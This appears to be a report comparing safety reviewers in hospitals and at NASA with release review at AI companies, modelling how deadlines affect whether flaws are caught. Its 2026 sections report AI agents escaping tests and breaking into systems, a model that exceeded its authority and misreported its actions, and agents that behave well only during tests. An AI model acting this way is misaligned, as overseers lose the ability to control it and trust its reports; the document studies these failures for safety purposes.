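The situation may have improved since. In a second survey, run by THIS Institute from July to September 2025, 42 percent said that improving safety culture was among their three most time-consuming tasks. Only 25 percent were their organization's sole specialist, down from 37 percent. The researchers warn that different people may have answered the two surveys and that NHS England had changed the wording of the priorities. The figures may also have improved because specialists who never found time for long-term work had left, since several leavers cited frustration.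 A larger study will run until 2028.

American hospitals have had a similar role for longer. Whittington (2006), in *Key Issues in Developing a Successful Hospital Safety Program*, notes that since 2001 their main accrediting body has required them to put someone in charge of safety. Whittington, who held such a job, thought that it should be paid even in a small hospital and that it depended on strong support from senior leaders and the board. This is one practitioner's experience, but it matches what the English specialists said.

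### Pharmacists on intensive care rounds

The most impressive result in this literature comes from hospital pharmacists, who are not safety officers. They are experts in one part of a ward's work, and they help treat patients as well as catch mistakes. Still, their work is a good test of what a knowledgeable reviewer can do inside a team without the power to refuse.

Pharmacists traditionally checked a prescription after the doctor had written it. In *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, Leape and colleagues (1999) instead had a senior pharmacist join the team's rounds in one intensive care unit, stay there for the rest of the morning, and remain on call until the end of the day. The hospital was Massachusetts General in Boston, according to the Harvard Gazette (2000).

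The researchers looked for preventable injuries caused by mistakes in ordering drugs. They reviewed the records of 75 randomly chosen patients from before the change and 75 from after it. For comparison, they did the same in a coronary care unit where no pharmacist had joined the rounds, with 50 patients from before and 75 from after.

In the unit with the pharmacist, the rate fell 66 percent, from 10.4 injuries per 1,000 patient-days to 3.5. In a ten-bed unit that is always full, that would mean about 13 injuries a year instead of 38. The rate in the coronary unit rose from 10.9 to 12.4, so a hospital-wide improvement probably doesn't explain the drop.

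The pharmacist made 366 recommendations about drug orders, and doctors accepted 362 of them. Recommendations chosen to avoid displeasing doctors might also be accepted this often, but they wouldn't have prevented so many injuries. The doctors were probably glad of the help, since Leape explained to the Harvard Gazette that doctors spend about 5 percent of their time thinking about drugs.

The study tested only one pharmacist in one unit of one teaching hospital, and someone less tactful might have achieved less. More than a year passed between the two periods, so other changes in the unit may have helped. The medical database PubMed labels the study a randomized trial, but the researchers randomly chose only which patients' records to read, not which unit got the pharmacist.

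A later study, *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, 2010), also found fewer prescribing errors and less harm to patients when a pharmacist worked on the ward. It took place in the Netherlands, where this arrangement was less common.

A study in a surgical intensive care unit helps to separate the effect of a pharmacist's expertise from the effect of having the pharmacist on ward rounds. In *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors*, doctors at first made errors in about 14 percent of the drug orders that researchers monitored. The figure fell to 5.1 percent when a pharmacist began reviewing patients' medication, and to 3.3 percent when the pharmacist also joined the rounds. Most of the improvement came from having an expert review the orders. The rounds may not account for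 all of the second drop, because errors had already been declining during the first stage as the team learned.

Presence may matter more for whether people take the advice. The review *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* reports that doctors at one Taiwanese hospital accepted 65 percent of pharmacists' recommendations to change antibiotics when these came in writing. They accepted 89 percent after pharmacists began making the recommendations face to face.

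At an AI company, the nearest equivalent of the pharmacist would be a fraud expert who sits with the team building a refund agent. The comparison works best for mistakes that the team would be happy to correct, because a doctor gains nothing from ordering the wrong dose, while a product manager may gain a lot from launching an agent on time.

### Infection control staff

Infection control staff cover a whole hospital, so they can't join every round. They count infections, look for causes and press the wards to change what they do. In the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) set out to learn whether this worked, in a project called the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC. ("Nosocomial" means caught in a hospital.)

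*Progress report on the evaluation of the efficacy of infection surveillance* (1981) describes a study far larger than the pharmacist ones. The sample was 339,044 patients in 338 hospitals, some admitted in 1970 and the rest in 1975 and 1976. The researchers grouped hospitals by how actively they tracked and controlled infections, then compared how their infection rates had changed.

Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs*, found that the most effective programs had reduced infection rates by 32 percent. Among hospitals without effective programs, the rate rose by 18 percent between 1970 and 1976. The effective programs had four things in common:

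- organized work on both tracking and controlling infections
- at least one infection control nurse for every 250 beds
- a doctor trained in infection control
- a system for telling surgeons the infection rates among their own patients.

The first three provide people who know the subject and have time for it, and the fourth gives surgeons information they would struggle to collect themselves. None of the four involves the power to close an operating room. A company could copy the fourth by sending every product team a monthly count of its agents' wrong refunds or unauthorized actions.

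However, hospitals chose their own programs, and a hospital that hires enough infection nurses may also be careful in other ways. The researchers adjusted for differences among the hospitals and their patients, but only those they had recorded. The 32 percent figure is for the whole program, so it doesn't show how much one more nurse or one more report would achieve. Hospitals have also changed a great deal since 1976.

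According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, only 0.2 percent of US hospitals in the mid-1970s had programs that worked against all four major types of infection. A program cost about $60,000 a year per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, and would pay for itself if it prevented about 6 percent of infections. By 1983 hospitals nationwide were preventing only 9 percent of infections, up from 6 percent in the mid-1970s. *Update from the SENIC project* (1985) reports that the share of hospitals reporting infection rates to individual surgeons had fallen from 19 to 13 percent.

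### Radiation safety officers and the Philadelphia implants

Radiation safety officers have the power the other roles lack. US regulations (10 CFR 35.24) require hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material to appoint one. The hospital must give the officer enough authority, time and organizational freedom to identify problems, start corrective action and stop unsafe work.

The veterans' hospital in Philadelphia had such an officer throughout its prostate brachytherapy program, which ran from February 2002 to June 2008. In brachytherapy, a doctor places dozens of tiny radioactive seeds in the prostate to kill a cancer. The hospital eventually reported 97 of its 116 procedures as "medical events" to the NRC, which regulates medical uses of radioactive material as well as nuclear plants. In these events, the prostate got much less radiation than the doctor had prescribed or nearby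 tissue got much more than expected. The NRC proposed a fine of $227,500 for eight violations.

There were early warnings. In February 2003, a doctor mistakenly put 40 of a patient's 74 seeds in the bladder, and in October 2005 the same thing happened with 45 of 90. Both times, the doctor revised the written prescription before the procedure ended to match the number of seeds implanted. Doctors were required to record what they had actually implanted, so this wasn't falsification, but because of the revisions, officials didn't count either case as a medical event at the time. NASA's foam strikes had gone without serious review in much the same way.

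Two medical physicists, whose job was to calculate doses, told inspectors they had thought a doctor was giving patients too little radiation. According to the NRC (2009), one had raised this with the doctor in 2002, and nothing changed. The other told a physician at the affiliated institution that supplied the program's staff under contract, but neither physicist told the hospital's radiation safety office.

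In late 2006, a computer fault stopped the Philadelphia VA hospital from calculating how much radiation each patient had received. The fault took about a year to fix, and doctors kept treating patients in the meantime. One of them, Gary Kao, testified that he had reported it several times and that his only choices were to stop the program or keep giving patients the care they needed, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Prostate Therapy Problems at the Philadelphia VA*.

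The radiation safety officer also knew that the dose calculations weren't getting done, and told the hospital's radiation safety committee so in September and December 2007. The committee assigned nobody to fix the problem. Meanwhile, the safety staff's quarterly audits reported full compliance for the written prescriptions, and the officer never finalized the annual audits for 2006 and 2007.

By September 2007 the officer knew that nobody was checking the doses and had the legal power to stop unsafe work, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the failure to act. It isn't clear why the officer didn't use that power. Stopping would have meant turning away cancer patients because evidence was missing, without proof that anyone had been hurt, which most people would find hard. NASA's managers had similarly wanted proof of danger before acting when they refused to get pictures of Columbia's wing.

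The program ended because of a simpler mistake. In April 2008, a doctor signed a preprinted form that listed a weaker type of seed than the treatment plan called for. The radiation safety officer ordered the seeds from the form without comparing it with the plan, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Brachytherapy Treatment of Prostate Cancer* (2010). A physicist then checked the delivery against the same form, so that check couldn't catch the error.

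A member of the safety staff noticed a problem a week after the implant. The officer first thought the dose would still be close enough to the prescription, but a calculation three days later showed that the patient had received 47 percent of the prescribed dose. The hospital then reviewed its earlier cases, and its director suspended the program on June 11.

Investigators disagreed about how much harm the program had done. An NRC consultant who reviewed 24 cases called the placement of the seeds "quite erratic" and thought it might have contributed to one patient's rectal bleeding. The inspector general found that rates of cancer recurrence and serious complications were within the normal range, and doubted that the usual dose measure could show whether an implant was good. The veterans' health system proposed a different definition of a medical event that would have cut the count to 17,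 still about one implant in six, but the NRC rejected it.

Philadelphia is one case, and investigators studied it because something went wrong. A radiation safety officer who quietly stops a bad treatment doesn't prompt a federal report, so nobody knows how often the power to stop treatments works. The case does show that an organization can't rely on that power alone.

One of the hospital's planned remedies would have let staff treat a patient only when the computer could produce the dose plans, and so would have relied less on their courage. An organization could apply the same rule to an AI agent by having it stop automatically when its logging fails, so that nobody has to choose between halting a useful service and running it without logs.

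### Clinical safety officers

In England, a company that makes health software must meet a safety standard called DCB0129, and the hospital or other organization that uses it must meet another called DCB0160. An NHS organization must not buy a digital tool unless the maker has met DCB0129, or deploy it until the organization itself has met DCB0160, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025). Both the maker and the user need a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management.

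The officer oversees a safety case, for example for an AI scribe that listens to a doctor talking with a patient and drafts the medical notes. The team first lists what could go wrong, such as a draft leaving out a penicillin allergy. It estimates how likely each problem is and how badly it could hurt a patient. Next it chooses controls, such as making the doctor read and approve each draft, and estimates the risk that remains. The team records all of this in a hazard log and keeps it up to date. A report then explains why the product is safe enough to use, and the officer has to approve the report.

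The maker can test the scribe on thousands of recorded conversations and count how often it omits an allergy. The hospital knows that its doctors see a patient every ten minutes and may approve a draft without reading it, so their review may be a weaker control than it appears in the maker's safety case. Having a safety officer at each organization is meant to bring both kinds of knowledge into the decision.

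The law requires the officer's signed approval, but most organizations seem to operate without it. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations, and 178 supplied at least some data, covering 14,747 uses of digital tools. About 70 percent of these uses had no documented safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. Only 17 percent had full assurance under both standards, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*.

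Those figures probably overstate the danger. The request, which James Paget University Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Request* reproduces, defined health software broadly enough to include clerical products, and an unassessed room-booking system is little cause for concern. A tool without paperwork may also be safe. But some organizations couldn't say what they had. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) had no validated data to answer one of the questions, and described clinical safety work as a small part of several people's jobs.

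The figures may be low mainly because no one routinely monitors or enforces the standards. A hospital that deploys a tool without its officer's approval usually faces no consequences. The officer's signature is therefore much weaker than the Navy's certificate, without which a submarine doesn't go to sea.

The standards cover AI tools as well as ordinary software. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England tells organizations to apply both standards. But AI makes the officer's job harder in two ways. The maker may replace the model behind the scribe, and then the hospital's estimate of how often the scribe leaves out an allergy may no longer hold. The maker may also let the scribe act, for instance by sending a referral itself. If the referral goes out before the doctor has read it, the hospital loses its main control, the doctor's review. The hospital's officer should reopen the safety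 case in both cases, but can do so only if the maker announces the change and the officer has time.

The hospital's officer also can't examine the model, a problem all buyers of agents share. A central body could solve this by assessing each product once, which would also save dozens of hospitals from repeating the same work. *Unfit for the future?*, a 2026 follow-up by Roy-Highley and colleagues, discusses this idea but warns that some risks depend on how each organization uses a tool, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*. A central assessor could measure how often the scribe omits an allergy, but wouldn't know whether a particular clinic's doctors read the drafts.

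### Knowledge against authority

| Role | Power | Distance from the ward | Measured effect | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety specialist | Advice, usually with access to the board | Varies; often shares the role with another job | None on patient harm | Specialists assessed their own work |
| Pharmacist on rounds | Advice | On the ward every morning | 66 percent fewer preventable injuries from drug orders | One unit, compared before and after |
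| Infection control staff | Advice and reports to surgeons | Cover the whole hospital | 32 percent fewer infections with a full program | Hospitals chose their own programs |
| Radiation safety officer | Can stop unsafe work | Separate office in the hospital | None; one program failed for six years | A single case, studied because it failed |
| Clinical safety officer | Required signature on software | One at the maker, one at the user | None on patient harm | Counts paperwork, including for clerical software |

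The two roles with measured benefits have expert knowledge but no veto. This fits the theory that whoever has the information has much of the real authority. The pharmacist didn't need the right to refuse an order, because a doctor who hears a good reason to change a dose will normally change it.

Authority still matters, but its effects are harder to measure. Researchers can count drug injuries and infections fairly easily, but they would struggle to count the treatments that a radiation safety officer prevented. The physicists in Philadelphia, like the pharmacist in Boston, worked beside the doctors, understood the doses and could only give advice. That was enough in Boston, where the doctors wanted the advice, but in Philadelphia one of the physicists advised a doctor and was ignored.

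The same hospital also had an officer with the power to stop treatments, so the two things a good reviewer needs, the ability to spot a problem and the authority to act on it, belonged to different people. The physicists suspected that the doses were too low, but neither told the officer, who could have acted on it. A rule requiring them to report their concerns to the officer might have done more good than giving the officer more power or the physicists more training.

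None of these studies randomly assigned reporting lines, so they can't show whether reviewers do better when they answer to the team or to someone outside it. In the pharmacist study, Leape and colleagues changed where the pharmacist worked in the morning but not who employed the pharmacist. Hospital pharmacists usually belong to a pharmacy department rather than to the doctors whose orders they check, so the Boston arrangement may have been closer to the split model than to the embedded one.

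An AI company with many product teams could run the missing experiment by placing a reviewer in each of 40 teams and randomly assigning either the product manager or the head of safety to appraise that reviewer. It could then plant the same harmless fault in a test version of each team's agent, and compare how many reviewers in each group found the fault and how many reported it. The two counts would help show whether the reporting line affects what reviewers know or only what they are willing to say.

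## How each arrangement fares when a deadline is near

Testing usually comes last, so a fixed launch date leaves the testers whatever time the builders haven't used. Suppose the refund agent's team plans ten days of tests before a Monday launch, and the payment code arrives six days late. The testers now have four days, though nobody decided to test less. They will probably run the quickest tests first, and if something odd happens on the last afternoon, someone will suggest looking into it after the launch.

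A deadline can also shift the burden of proof, make exceptions routine and discourage people from speaking up. All three happened at NASA in the months before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

### Counting down to February 19, 2004

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. NASA planned to launch Node 2, the part that would complete the core of the American section, on February 19, 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date was realistic when NASA approved it. By late summer 2002, delays had used up most of the spare time. NASA kept the date anyway, which meant flying ten shuttle missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to the launch.

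Columbia's last mission wasn't going to the station, but a delay would also threaten the Node 2 date because NASA planned to convert Columbia for station flights as soon as it landed.

Managers found time by cutting back some tests, skipping or postponing others that they had called requirements, and planning work over the holidays. Seven flight controllers lacked current certifications during Columbia's last mission, and NASA had scheduled five of them for the next one too, which would have left them little time to recertify. By December 2002 the managers expected Node 2 to launch a month or two late, but they were still taking extra risks to meet the scheduled date.

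The schedule also affected how managers treated exceptions. After foam hit a booster in October 2002, they told engineers to find the cause but set the due date after the next launch. That flight was urgent because it had to bring home a station crew nearing its 180-day limit in orbit. Managers then moved the due date past Columbia's launch too, so two shuttles flew before anyone had to explain the foam.

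Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how each safe flight makes the next exception easier to grant. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, wrote that when engineers can't keep up with a schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time."

Before the Challenger launch, NASA required a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, and Columbia's managers demanded much the same of the engineers who wanted pictures of the wing. Deadlines encourage this because when a launch will go ahead unless somebody stops it, every unanswered question counts in favor of launching. The schedule also influenced which questions managers thought to ask. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team mainly wanted to know what the foam strike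 meant for the next flight.

Workers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that NASA praised people for every extra day they found in the schedule, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible. Some senior managers denied any undue pressure, but the board believed the workers. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are under pressure should ask the reviewers, since the managers applying the pressure may not have noticed it.

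The board concluded only that the commitment to the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Interviews and charts could not have established much more.

### STS-121: two refusals and a launch

In July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, a one-pound piece of foam came off the fuel tank. It missed the shuttle, and NASA removed that section of foam from later tanks. Engineers still worried about the ice-frost ramps, the foam covering 37 brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. They tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it failed. In April 2006, NASA administrator Griffin announced that the next flight, STS-121, would use the old ramps, SpaceNews reported.

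NASA's engineers classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause a disaster at some point over about 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category, which NASA formally considered an unacceptable risk. The program manager, Wayne Hale, thought the risk was too high to accept at the program level and passed the decision up.

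The final review lasted two days and ended on June 17, 2006. Every member of the review board voted to launch except Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, who both wanted a better ramp first. They signed the flight certificate but wrote on it by hand that they were "no-go". They added that they didn't object to NASA going ahead.

Griffin gave his reasons in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and neither of its two disasters had come from them. Griffin thought the computer models were too pessimistic because they predicted more foam loss than cameras had recorded. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could wait in the space station for another shuttle. Managers estimated they could launch Atlantis about six or seven weeks after a call for help, while the station could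 support the extra people for about 82 days.

Griffin also argued that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. NASA needed the shuttle to finish the space station and had to retire it in 2010, so delaying flights might force the agency to launch six in the final year. Griffin said that worrying about the schedule four years ahead was the administrator's job, not that of the chief engineer or the safety office.

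O'Connor told reporters that a dissent would normally have led to another review at a higher level. But Griffin was that higher level, and he had sat through the meeting and already formally accepted the risk. O'Connor also thought the ramps threatened the shuttle much more than the crew. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said they believed the crew could return safely.

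Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, but that doesn't show who was right, because any single flight was likely to be safe either way. If "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7 percent per flight and about 11 percent over the 17 or so flights NASA had left. Griffin could then be right that a disaster was unlikely before the shuttle retired, and O'Connor and Scolese could still be right that the risk was too high.

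Griffin's argument from past flights deserved some suspicion because managers had reasoned the same way about Challenger's seals and Columbia's foam. The rescue plan was also weaker than it sounded. O'Connor acknowledged that the rescue shuttle would have had to fly with the same ramps because there would have been no time to change them.

Independence allowed O'Connor and Scolese to say no to the shuttle program, but it gave them no veto over the administrator, Griffin, who was responsible for both the program and its safety. Griffin said of the views of NASA's engineering and safety staff that "all of that is advice". The two officials formally declined to concur, but they still signed the certificate, and the shuttle flew.

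Their dissent helped ensure that the most senior person accepted the risk, and it led that person to explain the decision to reporters the same day. But it was always unlikely to change the decision, because Griffin had announced two months earlier that the ramps would fly unchanged.

### STS-119: a month's delay for a valve

In November 2008, as the shuttle Endeavour climbed to orbit, a piece broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank. The flight ended safely, but on a later flight a loose piece might puncture a pipe and let hydrogen into the engine compartment. NASA planned to launch Discovery on the next mission, STS-119, in February 2009. If it didn't fly by about mid-March, it would have to wait until April because of a Russian launch to the space station, and several later flights might be delayed too.

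*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes how NASA dealt with a valve problem over three reviews. Only 12 approved valves existed, and the manufacturer had stopped making them years earlier. Inspectors could find small cracks only by polishing a valve, which voided its certification to fly.

At the first review, on February 3, engineers said they didn't know how likely another break was or how much damage a loose piece could do. NASA organized tests and called a second review for February 20, although some engineers and safety staff doubted they would be ready.

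The second review lasted more than 13 hours. NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009) reported that the shuttle program recommended flying with the valves already installed and doing more analysis after the mission. But results were still arriving during the meeting, and a chart of safety margins had entries marked "to be determined". An engineer named Gene Grush learned by phone during the meeting that one test site had fired particles of the wrong material at the pipes. The particles were softer than a real fragment, so the good results proved less than everyone had thought, and Grush had to stand up and tell more than 100 people.

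Toward the end, the chairman, Bill Gerstenmaier, talked about how a delay would affect the station and the shuttle schedule. Some people felt this as pressure to vote yes, while others thought they needed the information. Gerstenmaier then gave the groups 40 minutes to talk among themselves before asking for their votes.

The engineering and safety organizations and some of the center directors opposed launching. *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009) reports that Gerstenmaier and the shuttle program manager, John Shannon, wanted to fly but were in the minority. They postponed the launch without setting a new date.

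Because of the delay, Charles Bryson, an engineer at the Marshall center, had time to try an electrical inspection method that others had dismissed because the probe seemed too big for the valve. It worked, and a team refined it until they could find cracks without polishing. Engineers also found that small cracks grew slowly, so a valve that passed inspection was unlikely to break on its next flight. At the third review, on March 6, they agreed to fly. Discovery launched on March 15 and completed its mission safely.

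An engineer leaving the second review said that "we had to say that we weren't ready and people listened to us". The story comes from NASA's own magazine, and NASA had a reason to favor it, but Harwood also reported that night that the two senior managers gave way.

NASA's decisions in 2006 and 2009 were too different to show that it had learned to listen in between. The engineers in 2009 needed a few more weeks of tests, while those in 2006 needed a new ramp that nobody yet knew how to design. The hazard in 2009, hydrogen in the engine compartment, could also have killed the crew during launch, when they couldn't take refuge in the station. And in 2009 Gerstenmaier hadn't announced the answer two months before the review.

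STS-119 shows what an effective objection looks like. The engineers could say specifically that they didn't know how large a piece might break off or whether the pipe could survive it, so their objection came with a list of work that would resolve it. A reviewer who says only "I'm not comfortable with this launch" is much easier to overrule, even if they turn out to be right.

### Shorter testing in 2025

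AI companies have a similar problem with deadlines, though rivals set many of them. Reports that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days appeared in April 2025, shortly before the company revised its Preparedness Framework. Johannes Heidecke, one of its senior safety staff, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

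Heidecke's reply is reasonable for tests that a company already knows how to run. If a computer can put 10,000 tricky requests to an agent overnight, there is no reason to take a month. But automation doesn't help much with a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Shortened testing is most worrying when the first unexpected result appears and there is no time left to deal with it.

The revised framework's exception for a rival's release can make matters worse, because a launch that adds to OpenAI's schedule pressure may also let it relax its safeguards.

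### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

AI companies were much more willing to pause development in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August, the month after it moved its safety teams under research. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

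During that second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

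Those are serious faults in an agent. A refund agent with the same faults might pay a claim without authority and then tell the customer-service manager that it had only opened a ticket.

Anthropic announced its own delays in November. Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited employees' use of one model while improving monitoring. Anthropic's next model slipped to January and more than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

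Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson says Anthropic delayed the model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says it delayed training. The difference matters because a model that has been trained but not released can already cause trouble inside the company.

Some employees evidently don't think the delays go far enough. Axios reported on November 24 that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Because these doubts are anonymous, outsiders don't know how many people hold them or what they have seen. But they suggest that more people at these companies may know of a problem than trust management to act on it.

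### Why did the companies stop?

Less than three months after Mark Chen promised safety staff at OpenAI an earlier and more direct role, the company dropped a model over concerns that its own researchers had raised during testing. A supporter of embedding would predict this outcome, and the company's reorganization is one possible explanation for it.

However, Anthropic also delayed its models, and it has a scaling officer and a trust that OpenAI lacks. Because the two companies did similar things in the same few months despite their different structures, the cause is more likely to be something they share.

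Both companies had just been through a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and, in some cases, broke into other organizations' systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults, exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, would have made such incidents more likely and harder to investigate. After such incidents, a manager needs little persuading that the test results are realistic. NASA was also most careful soon after an accident, and the danger is that this care fades as people forget.

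Public scrutiny probably helped too. Journalists were watching, and Johnson notes that a voter backlash against AI had helped to shape the midterm elections. Stopping a launch can be good for a company's reputation then. The evidence is also one-sided, because companies have a reason to announce the releases they stop and to keep quiet about the objections they overrule. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process."

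In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the decisions of the people who build it, and that a company can pull its rivals toward better practices by adopting them first. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as a demonstration of that belief. A chief executive's explanation of their own good conduct deserves some caution, but Anthropic did accept commercial costs.

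Stopping may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable than the one it shelved, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted. A delay of several weeks hurts a company in this industry, but it is easier to accept than a year without a new product.

The incidents and the leaders' choices seem to explain more than the organizational structure does. Neither offers much protection, because memories of incidents fade and chief executives change their minds or leave. None of the stops in 2026 clearly shows a reviewer blocking a launch that the chief executive badly wanted.

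### A model of finding and holding

A reviewer has to do two things to stop a flawed release. They have to find the flaw, and the finding has to hold when other people want to launch. So, roughly:

chance of stopping a flawed release = chance of finding the flaw × chance that the finding holds

O'Connor and Scolese found a danger in 2006 but were overruled, while the engineers who found one in 2009 had their objection accepted. Nobody has measured how likely reviewers of AI agents are to find a danger or to have their objections accepted, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

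| Reviewer | Finds the flaw | Finding holds | Stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Embedded, with time to spare | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Embedded, near a deadline | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

When the deadline is far off, the embedded reviewer is clearly better because they know more and the product manager has little reason to resist. Near a deadline, they still know more but lose most of the arguments. The two kinds of reviewer are equally good when the embedded reviewer's findings are upheld 56 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.56 is about 0.45. A company could estimate its own figure by checking what share of its reviewers' serious objections were upheld in the last week before past launches.

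The table assumes that a deadline affects only whether the finding holds, but a deadline also leaves less time to look for the flaw. If cutting testing from ten days to four lowers the embedded reviewer's chance of finding the flaw to 0.6 and the independent reviewer's to 0.3, their chances of stopping the release become 0.24 and 0.27. The independent reviewer is still slightly ahead, but neither is likely to stop the release.

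In the split model, the reviewer should find nearly as many flaws as an embedded reviewer and resist pressure nearly as well as an independent one. Suppose the reviewer finds 70 percent of flaws because colleagues are a little guarded, and stands by only 80 percent of those findings because of friendships with the team. The chance of stopping a flawed release is then 0.56, better than under either of the other arrangements near a deadline. If the figures are instead 60 and 70 percent, the chance falls to 0.42, slightly worse than with independent review. The case for the split model therefore depends on how many flaws the reviewer misses and how many findings the reviewer drops, which companies now hosting outside assessors could start to measure.

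A company can also use an embedded reviewer and then an independent one, and let either stop the release. Near a deadline, the embedded reviewer fails to stop 68 percent of flawed releases and the independent reviewer fails to stop 55 percent. If their failures are unrelated, both fail about 37 percent of the time (0.68 × 0.55), so at least one stops a flawed release about 63 percent of the time.

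In practice, the embedded and independent reviewers' failures will often be related. Both may rely on the same test results, in which case an agent that behaves well only during tests will fool both. The same chief executive may also overrule both. In the worst case, the embedded reviewer stops only releases that the independent reviewer would have stopped, and the chance falls back to 0.45. The Philadelphia hospital had a small version of this problem when a second check used the same mistaken form as the first. To get much benefit from a second reviewer, a company should give the two reviewers different tests and different people to appeal to.

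### The cost of stopping too often

A reviewer who stopped everything would catch every flaw. So the comparison has to include the sound releases that reviewers delay for nothing.

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 10 have a serious flaw. The independent reviewer knows less about the agents and wrongly stops 10 percent of the sound releases. The embedded reviewer, near a deadline, wrongly stops 3 percent of them.

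| Arrangement near a deadline | Flawed releases stopped, out of 10 | Sound releases stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Independent | 4.5 | 9 |
| Both, if their decisions are unrelated | 6.3 | 11.4 |

Adding the embedded reviewer to the independent one stops about 1.8 more flawed releases but causes about 2.4 more needless delays. If each needless delay costs $100,000, adding the reviewer is worthwhile when a flawed release costs more than about $140,000, not counting the reviewer's salary. The decision is easy for an agent that moves customers' money but much harder for one that books meeting rooms.

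Needless stops also weaken a reviewer's authority over time. A product manager who has had three launches stopped by false alarms will fight harder over the fourth, and the chief executive will be more inclined to listen. An independent reviewer's findings may stand 90 percent of the time only because the reviewer doesn't object often. This is another reason to prefer precise objections like those about the hydrogen valves, which NASA could test and then drop.

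### Protections that hold up under pressure

Companies can improve these chances without moving anyone between departments. The simplest way is to set the criteria before anyone knows the results. A retailer might decide in January that its refund agent must pay the right account in all 2,000 test cases, or the March launch will move by a week. If the agent then fails two cases, the product manager can't easily argue that two failures are acceptable. A company can also require that a new agent be no worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority, a test GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed.

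Fixed criteria help keep the burden of proof from shifting, because missing evidence counts as a failure. But people can still change the criteria or argue about what they mean. NASA had a category for unacceptable risks before STS-121, and Griffin disagreed that the ramps belonged in it. The criteria did ensure that Griffin had to make the decision, rather than the program manager.

An appeal to the board of directors helps when the chief executive is the one in a hurry. STS-121 showed that an appeal is worth little if the person hearing it has already promised the launch. Directors are less likely to have made that promise, but they also know less about the agent and may not meet for weeks. A company would need to name two or three directors who can hear an appeal within a couple of days, and keep the launch on hold until they answer.

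Requiring written reasons for overruling a reviewer is much less burdensome. It doesn't stop a launch, but it makes the decision-maker state assumptions that others can check. One of Griffin's reasons in 2006 was that he expected the old ramps to fly only a few times before NASA replaced them. In May 2007, after three flights, NASA was still planning the redesign. Written reasons should therefore have an expiry date. If a chief operating officer overrules the refund agent's reviewer, the officer could accept, in writing, losses of up to $60,000 a night until June 1. The old limit would then return unless someone signed again.

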